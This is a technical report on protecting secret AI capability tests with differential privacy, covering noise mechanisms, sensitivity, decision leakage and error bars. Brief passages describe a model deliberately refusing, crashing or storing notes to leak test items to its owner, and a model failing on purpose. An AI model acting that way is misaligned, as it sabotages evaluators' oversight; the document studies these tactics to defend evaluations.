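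A test owner should write down its secrets in pairs, as Pufferfish requires, even if it uses ordinary differential privacy. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, for example, pair "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but leave out the pair "healthy" and "not healthy". Readers may then learn whether Bob is ill, but not which disease he has. An evaluator could likewise let the model owner learn that the test covers virology, but not which of two viruses an item uses. If all ten items use the same virus, the noise has to cover all ten, so the evaluator should vary the virus between items.

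The pairs can also concern the number of items on a topic. At an epsilon of 1, preventing a model owner from distinguishing a test with three coronavirus items from one with none requires noise with an average size of 3 items, which is as large as the gap between the model's score of 17 and the danger line. The model owner could still find out whether coronaviruses made up most of the test.

### Who sees which score

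The test owner wrote the items, so the noise in the score only needs to hide their contents from everyone else. An enclave could send the exact score to the test owner and a noisy one, or none, to the model owner. If the test owner's staff grade the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the 2026 pilot, the test owner will know the exact score anyway.

Sending the model owner nothing protects the test items best, as long as the score has no visible consequences. But the owner then cannot fix a problem or contest a finding. A noisy score gives the owner some information to use for either purpose.

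The test owner should assume that anything it sends to a third party will reach the model owner. The model owner can read a published score, and a treaty partner or regulator may reveal a score when explaining a decision. Adding separately drawn noise for each recipient weakens the protection, because recipients who share their scores can average out some of the noise.

### When a decision gives the score away

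A test owner that keeps the exact score private will usually still want to act on it. Suppose a regulator receives the exact score and refuses a licence to any model that solves 20 or more items. Replacing one item can move a model's score from 19 to 20, which changes the probability of refusal from 0 to 1. The refusal therefore violates differential privacy at every choice of epsilon, for the same reason that releasing the exact score does.

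Decisions based only on a noisy score do not have this problem, because they are post-processing of a released result, but a regulator that looks at the exact score bypasses the noise.

The model owner can exploit such a decision to learn about the test items without seeing a score. Suppose another of its models has a true score of 21, and the regulator refuses it a licence. The owner removes the model's knowledge of coronaviruses, resubmits it and gets the licence. If the model's answers are repeatable, the owner knows for certain that at least one item depends on that knowledge.

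A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, so five of them carry at most 5 bits, compared with 27 for five exact totals. More detailed decisions reveal more. A fine that rises with every item above the danger line reveals the exact score of any model that crosses it, and a demand for new safeguards in one area suggests which topic caused concern. If everyone knows that the regulator would have acted at 20, doing nothing reveals that the score was below 20.

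Exact results can also weaken noise that the test owner adds elsewhere. Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe a table whose publisher has already released the exact sum of each pair of neighbouring cells. Anyone who knows one cell can work out all the rest. If the publisher later adds independent noise to each of k cells, each noisy cell gives an independent estimate of the first one, and an attacker can average these estimates to divide the variance by k.

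If a treaty body announced exact combined scores for pairs of topics and then released noisy scores for four topics at an epsilon of 1 each, the standard deviation of the noise on a topic would fall from 1.4 items to 0.7.

The simplest remedy is to base every visible decision on the same noisy score that the model owner receives. The licence, sanction or treaty step then reveals nothing more about the test items. The noise will occasionally cause a wrong decision, and the two sides have to accept this before they know whom it will hurt.

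That commitment is hardest to keep when the test owner can see that the noise has hidden a danger. Suppose the released score is 18 and the exact score is 24. Intervening would reveal that the exact score was worse than the released score, but holding back would let a dangerous model through. An enclave that never outputs the exact score would avoid this dilemma, but the test owner wouldn't learn of the danger.

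A written exception might be better for dangerous-capability tests. The test owner would act on any exact score above, say, 25, and would then treat the items as exposed and replace them. Such an exception leaks a little information even when nobody uses it, because the model owner can infer from the lack of action that the exact score was no higher than 25. The test owner should state that the formal guarantee no longer covers the whole procedure.

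The test owner can freely use the exact score for purposes that the model owner will never notice, such as planning its own research. Fewer uses meet this condition than one might expect. For instance, if the test owner responds to a high score by writing a harder test, the model owner may notice when its model's next score drops.

### What the noise leaves exposed

A useful release has to reveal some information about the test. The model owner can tell from a noisy score of about 17 that the test is moderately hard for its model. It can then estimate how difficult the secret test is by comparing that score with results on public tests. Noise that hid the difficulty would also hide how well the model did.

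The number of items is public too, and reporting percentages instead of counts would not hide it. The noise on an average over n items has a scale of 1/(nε), so a reader can calculate that n is 40 from a published epsilon of 1 and an average error of 2.5 percentage points. A test owner who wanted to hide the number of items would have to add more noise than is needed to protect the items.

The model owner may also learn a good deal about the test before it sees any score, by reading the evaluator's papers and job advertisements or asking former staff. If it is already 90% sure of an item's content, a score released at an epsilon of 1 can make it as much as 96% sure, but most of that confidence comes from what it knew beforehand.

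Background knowledge can also turn a harmless fact into a revealing one. Suppose the model owner hears that the evaluator has two tests, an easy one on hacking and a hard one on pathogens. The test's difficulty would then reveal its subject. No method can rule out every such case. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith note, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor showed that no useful release can guarantee that an attacker's beliefs will stay the same regardless of what the attacker already knows.

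The noise also does not correct for a model that fails on purpose. The released score would then be a reasonable estimate of a result that already understated the model's capability.

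## Calculating and adding the noise for one score

Suppose the test owner has decided to protect single items at an epsilon of 1 and wants to release one score. The amount of noise also depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most that replacing one item can change it. For a score f, the sensitivity is

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum covers every possible pair of neighbouring tests, and not only pairs that include the real one. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, separate the two numbers clearly. Epsilon is a policy choice, whereas sensitivity follows from the scoring rule, so the parties cannot negotiate it.

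### The procedure

1. The test owner fixes the number of items in advance, here 40, and drops none of them later, whatever the answers look like.
2. It chooses a scoring rule that gives every item a score between 0 and 1. A refusal, a crash or an unreadable answer scores 0.
3. The enclave runs the model on each item in a fresh context, meaning a new copy of the model with no memory or files left over from other items.
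4. The enclave adds up the scores. Replacing one item can change the total by at most 1, or the average by at most 1/40, so these are the sensitivities.
5. The enclave draws one random number from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, and adds it to the score.
6. It releases the result once.

The model owner may know every detail of this procedure, including epsilon and the noise distribution. Only the number drawn in step 5 must stay secret, because anyone who learned it could subtract it from the released score.

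The sensitivity in step 4 depends on what counts as a neighbouring test. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives the sensitivity of the total as U − L when the number of items is fixed and every item scores between L and U. A test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, so that items score from −1 to 1, therefore has a sensitivity of 2. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) instead defines neighbours by adding or removing a record. Under that definition, the sensitivity is the larger of |L| and |U|, which is 1 here. A test owner who used that formula for a test with a fixed number of items would add half the noise needed, and the true epsilon would be 2. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that underestimating the sensitivity by a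 factor of c multiplies epsilon by c.

### Why Laplace noise is enough

The Laplace distribution with scale b has the density 1/(2b) × e^(−|y|/b). The density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance b away from zero.

Take two neighbouring tests on which a model's exact scores are s and s′, and set b = Δ/ε. The densities of a released value t under the two tests have the ratio

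e^(−|t−s|/b) / e^(−|t−s′|/b) = e^((|t−s′| − |t−s|)/b) ≤ e^(|s−s′|/b) ≤ e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from t to s and to s′ can't differ by more than the distance between s and s′. The second holds because no replacement changes the score by more than Δ. The bound applies at every t, so integrating the densities over any set of results gives the definition of differential privacy.

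In the running example, the exact count is 17, and replacing one solved item with a failed one would make it 16. At an epsilon of 1, any released value of 17 or more is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the real test as under this neighbour. A released value of 16.5 is equally likely under both.

The chance that Laplace noise with scale b exceeds a distance d in either direction is e^(−d/b). *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives this bound for any sensitivity. Setting the chance to 5% gives d = b × ln 20, about three times the scale. The figures for 40 items follow.

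| Epsilon | Scale, in items | Scale, in percentage points | Standard deviation, in points | 95% range, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.2 | ±2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | ±7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 7.1 | ±15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 25 | 35 | ±75 |

At an epsilon of 1, the released score for a model that solves 17 items (42.5%) will usually be between 35% and 50%. The danger line of 20 items (50%) is at the top of that range, and the next section considers whether this much noise is acceptable when making a decision. At an epsilon of 0.1, the 95% range is wider than the whole test.

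### Whole-number noise for counts

Laplace noise turns a count of 17 into something like 17.83. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, analyse a version that adds only whole numbers, called the geometric mechanism or discrete Laplace mechanism. With α = e^(−ε), it adds the whole number z with probability

(1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|z|.

Neighbouring values of z differ in probability by a factor of exactly e^ε, and replacing an item changes the count by at most 1, so the privacy guarantee follows. At an epsilon of 1, the mechanism releases the exact count 46% of the time and comes within one item of it 80% of the time. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.36 items, slightly below the 1.41 for Laplace noise. Releasing the exact count this often is safe because the reader cannot tell which releases are exact.

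Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for a single count, no other mechanism with the same epsilon is more useful to any reader. Readers may differ in their prior beliefs about the score and in how bad they consider an error of a given size, provided that each considers a larger error at least as bad as a smaller one. Each reader then adjusts the released number to suit those beliefs and judgments. The test owner and the model owner can therefore use the same release even if they disagree about how bad an error would be.

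This mechanism suits a count of solved items and avoids the flaws in computer arithmetic that a later section covers. If items give partial credit in quarters, the enclave can count quarter-points, so the total runs from 0 to 160 and the sensitivity is 4. The factor α then becomes e^(−ε/4), and the noise is about as large as before when converted back to items.

### Gaussian noise and the meaning of delta

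Gaussian noise follows the familiar bell curve, but it cannot meet the definition used so far. With a standard deviation of σ, the density of a released value t is e^((2t − 33)/(2σ²)) times as high for an exact count of 17 as for 16. This ratio grows without limit as t rises, so no epsilon covers every possible result. A looser definition allows for the exceptions:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

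Here δ (delta) is a small extra probability by which the epsilon bound may fail. For a count with a sensitivity of 1, Gaussian noise meets this condition if

δ ≥ Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε × Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, σ has to be about 3.7 items, which is 2.6 times the standard deviation of Laplace noise. Even a delta of 0.001 requires 2.6 items.

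For one count, these figures show that Gaussian noise is larger than Laplace noise at the same level of privacy. *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) says that Gaussian noise is often smaller, which can be true when a test owner releases many numbers that all depend on the same item. With a delta of 0.00001 and a total epsilon of 1, Gaussian noise becomes smaller at about seven such numbers.

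Gaussian noise also has whole-number versions. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) shows that its version gives essentially the same privacy and accuracy as continuous Gaussian noise. Like the geometric mechanism, it works only on whole-number scores, so *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) advises converting other scores to whole numbers first.

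Choosing delta for a small test is awkward. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Clément Canonne, 2021) describes a procedure that publishes a random fraction delta of the records in full, yet satisfies the looser definition of differential privacy even with an epsilon of zero. On a 40-item test with a delta of 1/40, it would publish one secret item word for word on every run.

The test owner should base delta on the harm that one leaked item could do, not on the length of the test. The usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n, which is one in a million for a database of a million people but only 0.025 for a 40-item test. A delta of 0.001 might seem small enough for that test, but it would allow a procedure that publishes each item with a probability of 0.001, which would leak at least one of the 40 in about 4% of releases. If the probability were 0.00001, the same procedure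 would leak an item in about one release in 2,500.

Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, and Canonne notes that the methods people use in practice don't either. With σ at 3.7 and an exact count of 17, the ratio exceeds the promised limit of e (about 2.7) only when the released value is above about 30, which happens less than once in 6,000 releases. Even at 34, the ratio is only 3.5. Still, accepting a delta gains nothing when releasing one count, because Laplace or geometric noise is smaller and has a simpler guarantee.

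### Clipping, rounding and redrawing

A noisy count can fall below 0 or above 40. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) lists negative counts among the results that are hard to explain to non-experts. The simplest remedy is to report 0 for anything below 0 and 40 for anything above 40. *Utility-Preserving Privacy Mechanisms for Counting Queries* (2019) gives the resulting probabilities for the geometric mechanism. For example, at an epsilon of 1, a model that solves nothing is reported as scoring 0 about 73% of the time.

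Clipping uses only the noisy score and the public number of items, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. However, it biases scores near either end of the range. With Laplace noise at an epsilon of 1, a model that solves nothing would get an average reported score of 0.5 items. At an epsilon of 0.1, the same model would average 4.9 items, and a model that solves 17 items would average 17.4. Anyone who averaged the clipped scores of several weak models would overestimate their performance, so the test owner should also release the unclipped noisy score.

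Rounding the noisy score is equally safe. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds no bias to a count, but always rounding down lowers the average by half an item. Rounding before adding noise can require more noise. If the enclave first rounded the exact count to the nearest five, 17 would become 15 and 18 would become 20. One item could then change the score by 5, and the noise would have to be five times larger.

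Redrawing the noise when a result looks implausible would weaken the privacy protection, which depends partly on rare large errors. Suppose the count is 17 on one test and 16 on a neighbouring test, and the enclave rejects any noise of more than 3 items. The first test could then produce a released score of 20 but the second could not, so a score of 20 would rule out the neighbouring test with certainty.

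### Reporting only pass or fail

The test owner may want to disclose only whether the model reached the danger line. The enclave can add geometric noise to the count, report "fail" if the noisy count is 20 or more and "pass" otherwise, and keep both counts secret. Computing the verdict from the noisy count is post-processing, so the verdict has the same epsilon as the noisy count.

At an epsilon of 1, a model with exactly 19 correct fails 27% of the time and a model with exactly 20 fails 73% of the time. The second figure is e times the first, so at the threshold the verdict reveals as much as epsilon allows. The probabilities are the same as in randomised response, an old survey method in which each person gives a true yes-or-no answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and a false one otherwise. Further from the threshold, the verdict usually reveals much less. A model with 10 correct passes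 more than 99.99% of the time, and replacing one item barely changes that.

A verdict based on the exact count has no such guarantee, as the example of the licensing regulator showed. Dwork and colleagues state that a procedure without randomness can be differentially private only if it gives the same output for every possible test. If two tests lead to different verdicts and we replace the items of one with those of the other, one at a time, some single replacement must flip the verdict.

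A short output, such as the verdict, can still violate differential privacy because even a few bits may be about a single record (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*).

### How the sensitivity bound breaks

The proof above assumes that replacing one item changes the count by at most 1. If the evaluation software breaks that assumption, the protection may be much weaker than promised, even if the enclave draws its noise perfectly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), NIST's official guidance, uses the term "privacy hazards" for pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Four of them are particularly likely on capability tests.

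The first is memory that carries over from one item to the next. *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, by Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, describes an attack on databases in which the attacker's code examines one record at a time. When the code finds the record it is looking for, it sets a shared variable and then returns 1 for every later record. One record can thus change the total by almost the number of records in the database. The paper confirmed that PINQ, a system for differentially private queries, was open to attacks through shared variables.

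A model that can save notes could do the same on a secret test. It could refuse every question until it meets one about coronaviruses, then save a note to answer normally. The count would be 17 if the first item is about coronaviruses and 0 if no item is. With noise of scale 1, the model owner could tell these cases apart with 99.99% accuracy, although the privacy guarantee is supposed to limit that accuracy to 73%. Using a fresh copy of the model for each item prevents this, as long as the copies share no files, caches or network connection.

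Items can also affect each other even if the model retains no memory between them. If all 40 share one time limit, a long attempt at one leaves less time for the rest. If each question depends on earlier answers, replacing one item may change many later ones. The test owner therefore needs a separate time limit for each item and a fixed set of questions, and must grade each answer independently.

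Crashes need the same care. Haeberlen and colleagues found that Airavat, another query system, cancelled an entire query when it caught the code writing to a shared variable, so an attacker could learn something from the cancellation. A model could likewise crash on purpose on any question about coronaviruses. If the evaluator then withheld the score, that would reveal that the test contained such a question. The safe response is to give the item a default score of 0 and continue. This cannot increase the sensitivity, because 0 is already a possible score.

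The second hazard is dividing by the number of valid answers. Many evaluators leave out refusals and unreadable answers when they calculate a percentage. A model owner could exploit this with a model that gives a valid answer to only one question. If the model gets that question right, its score is 100%. Replacing that question with one it answers wrongly makes the score 0%. The sensitivity is therefore 100 points instead of 2.5, so noise set for 2.5 points and an epsilon of 1 actually gives an epsilon of 40. Scoring invalid answers as 0 and always dividing by 40 keeps the sensitivity at 2.5 points. If the number of valid answers matters, the test owner can release it as a separate noisy count, which adds to the total epsilon.

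The third hazard is counting the milestones in a long task as separate items. Suppose the 40 "items" are milestones in four simulated cyberattacks, ten in each. Replacing one simulation replaces ten milestones, so noise of scale 1 gives an epsilon of 10, as it did for a ten-item topic. To protect whole simulations at an epsilon of 1, the test owner has to treat the test as having four items worth 25 points each. The same error can occur when an evaluator runs each question several times, for example if ten runs of 40 questions are counted as 400 items. The evaluator should instead average the ten results for each question, which keeps that question's score between 0 and 1.

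The fourth hazard is a score with no upper limit, such as log-loss. Its sensitivity is infinite, so no fixed amount of noise is enough, as the attacks by Aggarwal and colleagues showed. The number of hours a model needs to finish a task also has no upper limit unless the test sets one.

The test owner can fix this by clipping each item's score before adding up the scores. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls this clamping, which moves any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. With log-loss, for example, the test owner could treat any probability below 1% for the correct answer as 1%. The largest penalty for one item would then be 4.6, and the average over 40 items would have a sensitivity of 0.115. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would still be substantial compared with 0.69, the log-loss of a model that answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question.

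The test owner has to choose the range before seeing any answers. If the owner set the upper limit at the largest observed penalty, one item could change the limit for all the others. A squared-error score would avoid this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why the model's own randomness is no substitute

The variation in a model's answers between runs can exceed the noise that differential privacy requires. Suppose a model always solves 12 of the 40 items, always fails 18, and has an even chance of solving each of the other ten. Its average count is 17, with a standard deviation of 1.58 items. Laplace noise at an epsilon of 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41 items.

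Yet the exact count still gives no guarantee. This model can score anything from 12 to 22. Replacing an item it always solves with one it always fails would change the range to 11 to 21. A score of 22, which occurs once in 1,024 runs, would therefore prove that the original item was on the test. Dwork and colleagues show that two distributions can be almost identical overall even when the ratio of their probabilities for some result is infinite. They reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy, in which a method protects most records but exposes an unlucky few.

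Calibrated noise protects a model that answers at random, provided that its results on different items are independent. If the results on the other 39 items are held fixed, replacing the remaining item still changes the count by at most 1.

The model owner can also make the model's answers repeatable, or have the model derive its random choices from a sequence the owner knows. The enclave must therefore draw the noise itself, from a source the model owner cannot predict or influence.

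## Judging whether a few dozen items can support a decision

At an epsilon of 1, Laplace noise on a count has a standard deviation of 1.4 items, however long the test is. That is 3.5 percentage points on the 40-item test but a negligible 0.04 points on a test of 4,000 items. Whether the noisy score can still support a decision depends on how many items the test has, how uncertain the score already was, and how close the model is to the danger threshold.

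### How large current tests are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describe the tests each company ran on a new model and list the number of items in each test. Together they give a fair picture of current practice.

| Subject | Test | Items | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | 322 | OpenAI |
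| Biology | TroubleshootingBench (laboratory protocols) | 156 | OpenAI |
| Biology | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | OpenAI |
| Biology | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | OpenAI |
| Biology | Evading DNA synthesis screening | 10 | Anthropic |
| Biology | Long-form virology | 2 | Anthropic |
| Cyber | ExploitGym | 869 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 262 | OpenAI |
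| Cyber | FrontierCyber | 226 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 183 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | Firefox 147 exploits | 50 | Anthropic |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 41 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | Sandbox Bench | 22 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | Atomic Challenges | 22 | OpenAI |
| Cyber | CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 10 | OpenAI |

The median of these 15 tests has 60 items, and seven have 50 or fewer. Some of the larger tests draw many items from the same source. TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each of 52 protocols, and the 262 items in SRE-Bench come from 19 programs. A test owner who wanted to hide a whole protocol would have to treat TroubleshootingBench as a test of 52 items.

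Many of these tests are public, but two short ones are not. Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI wrote the 60 tacit-knowledge questions together and never published them. In Sandbox Bench, 21 of the 22 targets involve flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about, so OpenAI does not name the software.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists an automated test for chemistry. OpenAI uses its biology results as a stand-in, and Anthropic had chemistry experts rate the model. Two of them found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

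Tests stay short because good items are expensive to write and to run. According to AISI's *HiBayES*, solving a single task in a complex agentic test often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens.

### Sampling, repeat runs and privacy noise

Three sources of randomness affect a released score. The evaluator may, by chance, have written items that suit this model, which is sampling error. The model may have solved more or fewer items than it would on another run. The enclave has also added privacy noise.

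Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to keep the effects of items and runs apart. Suppose an evaluator draws t of T available sources, such as topics or code repositories, and then V of the N items in each source. Without the privacy noise, the variance of the average score is

(1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N) × σ_w²/(tV) + σ_a²/(tV).

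Here σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² is the variance between items from one source, and σ_a² is the variance between attempts at the same item. The factors 1 − t/T and 1 − V/N shrink as the evaluator uses more of the pool. They reach zero when the evaluator uses every source and item, leaving only the variance between attempts.

If two sides agree on a danger line of 20 correct on one particular 40-item test, the test itself is the standard. There is no wider pool of items to consider, so sampling error does not count. A pass then means only that the model solved fewer than 20 of these items. Anyone who uses the result to judge the model's abilities with pathogens or software flaws in general has to account for sampling error. For a model that solves 17 of 40 independent items, that error has a standard deviation of 3.1 items, or 7.8 percentage points.

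Sampling error is larger when items are related. Qiu studied SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, and found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The textbook formula approximates the equivalent number of independent items by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same source. With Qiu's estimate of ρ for SWE-bench, 0.037, four topics of ten items would be equivalent to 30 independent items. With the 0.74 Qiu found for variants of the same school maths problem, they would be equivalent to about five, so ten small variations on one idea give little more information than one item.

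A model's score on hard tasks can vary considerably between runs. OpenAI reports that on CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular ran, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once but had an average success rate of 59%. If the nine were equally hard for the model, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 challenges, the same as that of the privacy noise at an epsilon of 1.

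The agreement has to specify the number of runs as well as the items. If the standard is the model's average score over many runs, a single run measures it imperfectly. A standard based on one official run avoids that measurement error, but a model near the pass mark might pass one day and fail the next.

### When the noise outweighs sampling error

Privacy noise matters most when it is large compared with the uncertainty a reader already had. Suppose a model solves each of n independent items with probability p. Sampling gives the count of correct items a variance of np(1 − p), and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε adds 2/ε². The noise is the larger of the two when 2/ε² > np(1 − p), which rearranges to

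n < 2/(p(1 − p)ε²).

At p = 0.5 the right-hand side is 8/ε². The table shows this crossover for four values of ε, along with results from the same arithmetic for the 40-item test, where sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 3.2 items. The last column gives the length of a test whose exact score would be as precise as the noisy score from 40 items.

| Epsilon | Noise exceeds sampling error below | Standard deviation of noise, in items | Both errors together, in items | Equivalent exact test |
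| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 items | 1.4 | 3.5 | 33 items |
| 0.5 | 32 items | 2.8 | 4.2 | 22 items |
| 0.2 | 200 items | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7 items |
| 0.1 | 800 items | 14.1 | 14.5 | 2 items |

One release at an epsilon of 1 therefore reduces precision about as much as leaving out seven of the 40 items, which most evaluators could accept. At an epsilon of 0.1, the released score would be about as precise as a score from two items with no added noise.

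The crossover comes at a larger test size for models that almost always fail or almost always succeed, because their sampling error is small. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench. At that success rate and an epsilon of 1, the privacy noise is larger than the sampling error on any test of up to 46 items.

Ordinary choices can quickly reduce epsilon to 0.2 or 0.1. If five submissions have to share a total epsilon of 1 equally, each gets 0.2. Protecting a whole ten-item topic at an epsilon of 1 requires an item-level epsilon of 0.1. With fixed topics, replacing an item changes only one of the four topic scores, so each score can use the full epsilon of 1. But each topic score is less accurate than the overall score because the same amount of noise is spread over ten items instead of 40.

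| What the test owner releases | Epsilon for each score | Standard deviation of noise, in points | Sampling error at p = 0.5, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One total, protecting single items at 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Four topic scores from one submission | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Five totals sharing an epsilon of 1 | 0.2 | 18 | 7.9 |
| One total, protecting a whole topic at 1 | 0.1 | 35 | 7.9 |
| Four topic scores from each of five submissions | 0.2 | 71 | 16 |

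The last row describes a breakdown by topic for each of a model owner's five models, which the owner might well request. The noise has a standard deviation of 71 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which makes the breakdown worthless.

The crossover formula can understate how much the privacy noise matters, because it compares the noise with sampling error. If two sides have agreed to treat the test itself as the standard, there is no sampling error, and it is more useful to compare the noise with the distance between the model's score and the danger line.

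### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm occurs when a model below the danger line gets a released score that triggers action. A missed violation occurs when a model at or above the line gets a released score that does not. (Here both terms refer to the exact count on this test.)

The model in the running example answers 17 items correctly, so the noise must add at least 3 to cause a false alarm at the threshold of 20. Laplace noise adds d or more with probability ½e^(−εd). For d = 3, the probability of a false alarm is therefore 2.5% at an epsilon of 1 and 27% at 0.2. With whole-number noise, which suits a count, the probability at an epsilon of 1 is 3.6%.

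Run-to-run variation may cause more false alarms than the noise does. The model from the previous section always solves 12 items and has an even chance on each of ten others. It averages 17, but without any noise it still reaches 20 on 5.5% of runs. Adding noise at an epsilon of 1 raises that to 7.5%.

Missed violations need more attention, because the same noise that rarely hurts a model at 17 often rescues one at the line. A model with exactly 20 correct gets a released score below 20 half the time, whatever epsilon is. The test owner can reduce this by acting at a lower released score. If it acts at 20 − m, it misses a model at 20 with probability ½e^(−εm). Setting this to 5% gives a safety margin of

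m = ln(10)/ε ≈ 2.3/ε items.

At an epsilon of 1, the margin is 2.3 items, so the test owner acts on any released score of 17.7 or more. At an epsilon of 0.2, the margin is 11.5 items.

| Epsilon | False alarms at 17 correct, no margin | Margin for 5% missed violations | Released score that triggers action | False alarms at 17 correct, with margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.8 | 19.2 | 0.06% |
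| 1 | 2.5% | 2.3 | 17.7 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4.6 | 15.4 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 11.5 | 8.5 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 23 | −3 | 93% |

The margin hurts the model owner by making false alarms more likely. At an epsilon of 1, it raises the chance of a false alarm for the model at 17 from one in 40 to one in four. At an epsilon of 0.1, the trigger falls below zero, and even a model that solves nothing would set it off 63% of the time. The two sides would have to negotiate how to divide these errors between them, which a later section discusses.

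To keep both errors at 5%, a model's exact count has to be at least two margins below the line. At an epsilon of 1, that is 4.6 items, so only models with 15 correct or fewer meet the requirement. For a model with 17 correct, epsilon would have to be at least 1.54. At an epsilon of 0.2, the required gap is 23 items, which no model could meet because the line is at 20.

These error rates depend on epsilon and on the distance to the line, counted in items, not on the length of the test. A longer test helps because the same percentage gap then spans more items. A short test can still support a decision if the result is lopsided, as three published results illustrate.

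- On Anthropic's DNA screening test, Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and the lower of two concern levels requires all ten. Noise at an epsilon of 1 would bridge a gap of nine about once in 16,000 releases.
- On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI's threshold is 80%, or 48 correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, which is 38 correct, but 90% if its refusals count as successes. The rule for refusals moves the score by 16 items, while the noise typically moves it by one or two.
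- On Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. If the company released each task's score at an epsilon of 1, the noise would put the 0.81 below the threshold 49.5% of the time. A verdict on that task would be little better than a coin toss.

### Error bars that include the noise

Many evaluators who report error bars use the standard formula p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed fraction correct and n is the number of items. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models with known success rates on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They generated 80,000 sets of results and counted how often each of several kinds of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% intervals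 contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on shorter tests.

The formula fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because it then gives an error of zero. GPT-6 Astra got all 41 ExploitBench items right, and the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, gives a range of 91% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

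Some evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average moves. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for tests of fewer than 100 items and warns against using the bootstrap. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out a ten-item topic score even before anyone added noise.

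The Bayesian interval extends easily to a noisy score. A reader needs only the released count t, the number of items n and epsilon, and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the released count before any clipping or rounding.
2. Give each possible exact count k, from 0 to n, a weight of e^(−ε|t − k|), which is proportional to the chance that the noise turned k into t. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
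3. If the test itself is the standard, stop here. The middle 95% of the weight gives the range for the exact count.
4. If the question is how the model would do on similar items, take the Beta distribution for each k and average them all, using the weights. The middle 95% of the result is the interval.

If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, so are all exact counts, and the weights in step 2 therefore depend only on the noise. The calculation uses no secret information, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

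| Score of 17 out of 40 | Exact count on this test | Success rate on similar items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 17 | 28% to 58% |
| Released at an epsilon of 1 | 14 to 20 | 27% to 59% |
| Released at an epsilon of 0.2 | 4 to 31 | 11% to 79% |

An epsilon of 1 matters little to someone interested in the model's general ability, as the right-hand column shows. Forty items already leave that person so uncertain that the noise widens the range by only a point at each end. The middle column matters more to the parties to an agreement. Without the noise, they would have known the exact count, but now they have a range of seven values that includes the danger line.

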